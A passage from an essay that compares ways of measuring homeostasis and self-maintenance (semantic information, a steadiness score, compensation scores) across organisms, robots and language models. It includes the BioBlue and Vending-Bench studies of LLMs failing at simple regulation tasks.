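An experimenter has to know the field to calculate either number. She can work it out in a model with one equation, but with a real robot she would have to start copies in many different states and improve their conditions by different amounts until they recovered. Testing just three variables at ten levels each would require 1,000 starting states.

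The measure also can't score very good regulators. The field is zero in the viable region, so a robot that always charges early enough to stay there never gets a score. It has to be pushed into difficulty first, which is another reason for the fourth step. A system can also score highly while following the norm "blindly", as Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cell does.

### Information that matters for survival

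Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, measure whether correlations between a system's state and the state of its surroundings help the system to go on existing. Information theorists call such correlations syntactic information and measure them in bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert aim to identify the part that has significance for the system itself, which they call semantic information.

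One method is to scramble the correlations between a system and its environment and measure how much worse the system does. For example, some birds hide food and remember where they put it. If an experimenter moved each bird to a random place, its memories would no longer match the hiding places, and more birds would die within a year. Swapping rocks between fields would make no such difference, because about as many would crumble within a year as if they had been left in place. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm sea under cool air would also be much the same an hour later.

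In symbols, let $x_0$ be the initial state of the system and $y_0$ that of its surroundings. Full scrambling replaces their joint distribution with the product of the separate ones:

$$p(x_0, y_0) \;\rightarrow\; p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$$

The birds still have the same range of memories and the forests the same range of hiding places, but nothing connects them. Both versions then run for a time $\tau$. The value of the information is

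$$\Delta V = V(p_\tau) - V(\hat{p}_\tau)$$

where $p_\tau$ describes the states of the original systems at the end and $\hat{p}_\tau$ those of the scrambled ones. $V$ is the viability function, which measures how far the system still exists. The value can be negative. A mutant bacterium that detected food and swam away from it would do better without the information.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also scramble only part of the information, by making some states of the surroundings indistinguishable to the system. The amount of semantic information is the least information the system can keep without lowering its viability. In their example, food is in one of two places with equal probability, and the system has one bit of information about which. It also has 1,000 bits of information about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival, so only one of its 1,001 bits is semantic.

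This measure gives a reason to treat hurricanes differently from birds, which the compensation score does not. A hurricane replaces the energy it loses, but what it does depends very little on information about where it is. However, a system can need to compensate without needing information. If every room in a building has its charger in the same corner, scrambling a robot's information about the charger's position changes nothing, so this method gives that information no value, even though the robot's battery would still run out if it stopped charging.

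Scrambling the initial correlations also misses information that a system acquires later. A bacterium, for example, may start with no information about where the food is and acquire it by swimming. Kolchinsky and Wolpert handle such cases with a second version of the method that scrambles the continuing flow of information from the environment to the system.

A harder problem is how to define $V$. They use negative entropy:

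$$V(p_\tau) = \sum_{x} p_\tau(x)\log p_\tau(x)$$

Entropy measures how widely a system's probable states are spread. An organism is alive in only a tiny fraction of the ways its atoms could be arranged, so an organism whose state is very uncertain is unlikely to be alive. Staying in a low-entropy state is therefore necessary for survival, but not sufficient.

This weakness is obvious in robots. If each of many robots has a charger in one of 100 rooms and a memory of which room it is, and an experimenter shuffles the memories, only one robot in 100 finds its charger. If we record only whether each robot is running or flat, the entropy rises from 0 to about 0.08 bits, so the loss of viability looks tiny although 99 per cent of the robots have stopped. An animal's entropy rises after death because its body decays, but a flat robot stays as it is. For machines, another of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's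 options seems better, the probability of being in a specified set of viable states. In this example it falls from 1 to 0.01, but someone has to specify the set.

The formula also measures only whether a system persists, not whether it maintains itself. If we scrambled the information in a language model, its stored copy would be just as intact an hour later. Within a year, the company would probably withdraw the model because its answers were useless, and the value of its information over that year would then be positive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define semantic information as the information a system needs to maintain its own existence, but here the company maintains the model.

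### A score for steadiness

Fernández, Maldonado and Gershenson (2013), in *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis*, propose a much simpler measure, which needs no viability function and no experiment. They write down the state of the system at successive times, as a row of symbols with one symbol for each variable. Let $d$ be the fraction of variables that differ between one row and the next. With $m$ rows, homeostasis is the average of what stays the same:

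$$H = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=1}^{m-1}\bigl(1 - d(X^t, X^{t+1})\bigr)$$

A system that never changes scores 1, and a system in which every variable changes at every step scores 0. Two variables that alternate between 11 and 00 therefore score 0, although their behaviour is regular. If we read two steps at a time, each pair of steps is identical to the last, so the score is 1. Fernández and colleagues recommend calculating the measure at several scales for this reason.

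They tried it on random Boolean networks, in which each node is on or off and changes according to a fixed, randomly chosen rule that depends on the states of other nodes. They averaged the results for 1,000 networks of 100 nodes each. Networks with few connections settled down and had high homeostasis. Those with many connections kept changing and scored about 0.5, because two unrelated rows of zeros and ones agree in about half their places by chance.

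For the cleaning robot, we could divide the battery's range into ten classes of 2 units and take a reading every hour. Without charging, the level moves to a new class in 80 per cent of readings, so $H = 0.2$. With charging, it does so in 5 per cent, so $H = 0.95$. But the score depends on how often we take readings. If we take one every minute, the robot scores about 0.99 even without charging. The score also depends on the range we choose. When Fernández and colleagues compared the variables of a simulated Arctic lake, they scaled each variable between its own lowest and highest values. With that scaling, a steady fall of 16 units and a steady fall of 1 unit over the same ten hours would get the same score.

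A more serious objection is that a flat battery and a rock both score 1. Fernández and colleagues write that homeostasis does not imply an immobile or stagnant state, but immobile systems get the highest score on their measure. Regulation can even lower the score. A mammal keeps its temperature constant by changing its sweating, its breathing and the flow of blood to its skin. If we record these four variables and three of them change at every step, the mammal scores 0.25. Recording only temperature would solve this, but only because we would already have decided which variable the animal regulates.

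The same chapter contains a measure of autopoiesis that divides the complexity of a system's behaviour by the complexity of its surroundings' behaviour. Complexity is highest midway between complete order and complete randomness, and a score of 1 means the system and its surroundings are equally complex. The score compares patterns of activity, so it does not show whether a system's organisation is its own and is not evidence of self-production in Maturana and Varela's sense. In one set of trials, a network of 32 nodes coupled to a network of 96 had an average score of 3.4, although no node in either network produces or repairs another.

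### Language models that have to hold a quantity steady

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models the job of a regulator in a very simple simulation. The instructions told the model that it was an agent living in a simulation and that it would receive information about a level inside its body. At each step, it answered with the number of potatoes it wanted to eat. The level $L$ then changed as follows:

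$$L_{t+1} = L_t + a_t + \Delta_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the number of potatoes and $\Delta_t$ is a random whole number from −5 to 3. The average of $\Delta_t$ is −1, so if the model ate nothing, its level would fall by about 100 over the 100 steps of a run. The model earned 1 point for each potato. Whenever its level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the deviation. It received these scores separately, along with the whole history of the run.

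Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, running each model ten times on each task. They did most of the work at a hackathon in January and February 2025. Both models largely succeeded at keeping a single level near its target.

The models did much worse with two levels, although the levels were independent and the model could feed each separately. They often behaved sensibly for tens of steps before going wrong. In one run of GPT-4o mini, the second level was 31 units above its target after 66 steps. The model then added 5 units at nearly every step, and the level finished 131 units too high. At the last step, the model earned 5 points for feeding that level and lost 1,310 for the excess. In another run, a model was adding more than 300 units at a time near the end, and one level finished almost 11,000 units above its target.

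These levels tended to fall by themselves, so a model that had overshot only had to wait without adding anything. Compensating for a tendency includes leaving it alone when it is already going the right way. The models could do this with one level but often failed with two. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same research, also describes the opposite failure, in which a model stopped correcting the drift in one level, and once in both.

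Another task was about matching a rate. The model harvested potatoes from a plot that held at most 20, and what it left behind regrew according to

$$P_{t+1} = \min\bigl(20,\ (P_t - h + 1)^{1.1}\bigr)$$

where $P_t$ is the stock and $h$ the harvest. A full plot recovers completely from a harvest of 5, so a patient model could collect about 500 potatoes in 100 steps. One that took all 20 at once, and then whatever grew back, would get about 120. Neither model did well. GPT-4o mini let the plot fill up but then took too little, often repeating the same pattern of answers, while the other model took too much without quite exhausting the plot.

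Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations for the failures but did not test them. For example, a model may copy its own recent answers instead of responding to the latest numbers, or its training may have favoured adding up rewards in a way that lets one goal crowd out another. The researchers found the failures partly by reading logs by hand, and they describe recurring patterns without giving overall failure rates. The results are good evidence that these two models could lose control of a simple task they had seemed to understand, but weak evidence of how often this happened. They provide no evidence about the much more capable models that developers have released since.

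The norm in these tasks is an instruction set by the prompt and the scoring rule, and an experimenter could reverse it by editing a line of text. The tasks describe a level inside the agent's body, but this description doesn't give the model a body. The simulation also ran for all 100 steps however far the level strayed, so losing control of the level never stopped the process meant to regulate it. The tasks therefore test whether a model can keep to an instruction over a long period. That matters to anyone who relies on the model, but passing or failing is little evidence of whether it has norms of its own.

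On a related task, models had to divide their effort between two running totals. Pihlakas and colleagues report that the models performed notably better when given a hint that balance was beneficial. This is expected of an instructed norm, whose influence on the model depends on the wording.

They also cite Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson in which a model runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. These failures had no clear connection to when the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, filled up. The stock really does run down unless the model replaces it, so this comes closer to practical regulation than eating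 imaginary potatoes, although running out of stock makes the business fail without harming the model.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) uses the term "goal drift" for cases where a task description becomes diluted over a long context and the agent's effective aim moves away from it. The paper proposes "goal homeostasis" as a remedy, in which the agent is brought back to its original task as it works. One could apply the compensation score to the agent's closeness to its task by measuring how far it strays with and without reminders. If a separate program issued the reminders, though, the compensation would come from that program rather than from the agent.

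### Who chooses the variables?

For each of these measures, someone has to choose what to measure. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that in their framework the scientist chooses the viability function. They had rejected theories that define meaning by an assigned goal, such as making money on the stock market, because the meaning then belongs to the person who assigned the goal. They defend their own choice by arguing that a viability function applies to any physical system, and that a system has to exist to achieve almost any other goal. This is a reasonable defence of measuring existence, but it doesn't settle which states of a robot count as existing, since a robot with a flat battery or an erased memory is still physically present.

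Barandiaran and Egbert also say that the term "essential variable" needs further explanation. One difficulty they raise is that a variable can stop describing the system. While a cell is intact, the concentration of its catalysts describes the cell, but once the cell bursts, the same measurement describes the contents of the dish. Similarly, if someone copies a software agent's notes into a second agent, it is unclear which agent's condition the length of the notes describes.

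For robots, Candia-Rivera's candidate variables include energy, heat, strain on the motors and the total burden of past internal activity. He also allows the penalty for being too high to differ from the penalty for being too low. This suits a battery, which ages a little faster when it is full but stops the robot when it is empty. Such a list is a sensible starting point, but it reflects what engineers know about how robots break.

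An experimenter could instead use Ashby's procedure for finding essential variables. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a more automatic method, which is to search for the timescale and the division between system and surroundings that maximize semantic information. A complicated machine has so many variables and combinations of variables that, in any such search, some will by chance look regulated. The experimenter should therefore check the result on data not used in the search.

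### Steadiness without regulation

Some variables are steady because nothing moves them, such as the distance between a robot's wheels. Others are steady by arithmetic. For example, ignoring losses, the charge in a battery plus the energy it has supplied minus the energy it has taken in is constant, whatever the robot does. Measuring the drift with regulation disabled excludes both kinds of variable, because neither drifts.

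Insulation is harder to rule out. If coffee cools by 1.6 degrees a minute in an open cup and by 0.1 in a vacuum flask, the flask "compensates" for 94 per cent of the drift, like the robot. Testing in a colder room doesn't expose the difference, because the open cup loses heat faster there and the flask still prevents about the same proportion of the loss. To distinguish the flask from a regulator, we have to look inside it for something that changes its activity when conditions change. The robot drives to its charger more often when its battery drains faster, but no part of the flask adjusts in this way. This test is close to Barandiaran and Moreno's requirement for a partly independent regulator.

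A robot's charging behaviour may be a separate piece of code that an engineer can switch off, but the parts that regulate a cell or a trained neural network may also have many other functions. If disabling them stops the whole system, the measured drift will include damage unrelated to the missing regulation, so the compensation score will be too high.

### Imitated compensation

A trained machine can also behave correctly without responding to the state its behaviour should depend on. Suppose the cleaning robot learned during training that going to the charger at fixed times worked well. It adds 1.5 units an hour on average and scores 94 per cent without checking its battery. If the engineer fits a heavy brush that doubles the drain to 3.2 units an hour, the robot still adds 1.5, and its score drops to 47 per cent. A robot that responded to its charge level would visit the charger about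 twice as often, provided it could get there in time.

The language models' habit of repeating themselves may be a similar case. Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that a pattern of answers that suited the task at first can become wrong when the state of the simulation changes. Until then, repetition and regulation would look the same in the log. An experimenter could distinguish them by changing the direction of the drift halfway through a run.

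Testing a robot with unfamiliar disturbances can reveal that it follows a fixed schedule, but not where its standard came from. A robot that responds correctly to every possible change in how fast its battery drains may still be following a target that its programmer chose. A more revealing test would change what the robot needs, for example by replacing its battery with one that overheats above 12 units. A robot trained to charge to 15 would keep doing so and damage itself, much as a cell that can no longer use food may keep swimming towards it. If the robot stopped at 12, it would be regulating its charging by the effect on its own body. The engineer would then want to know why it treats heat as bad, since it might only be following a temperature limit that somebody chose and wrote into its code.
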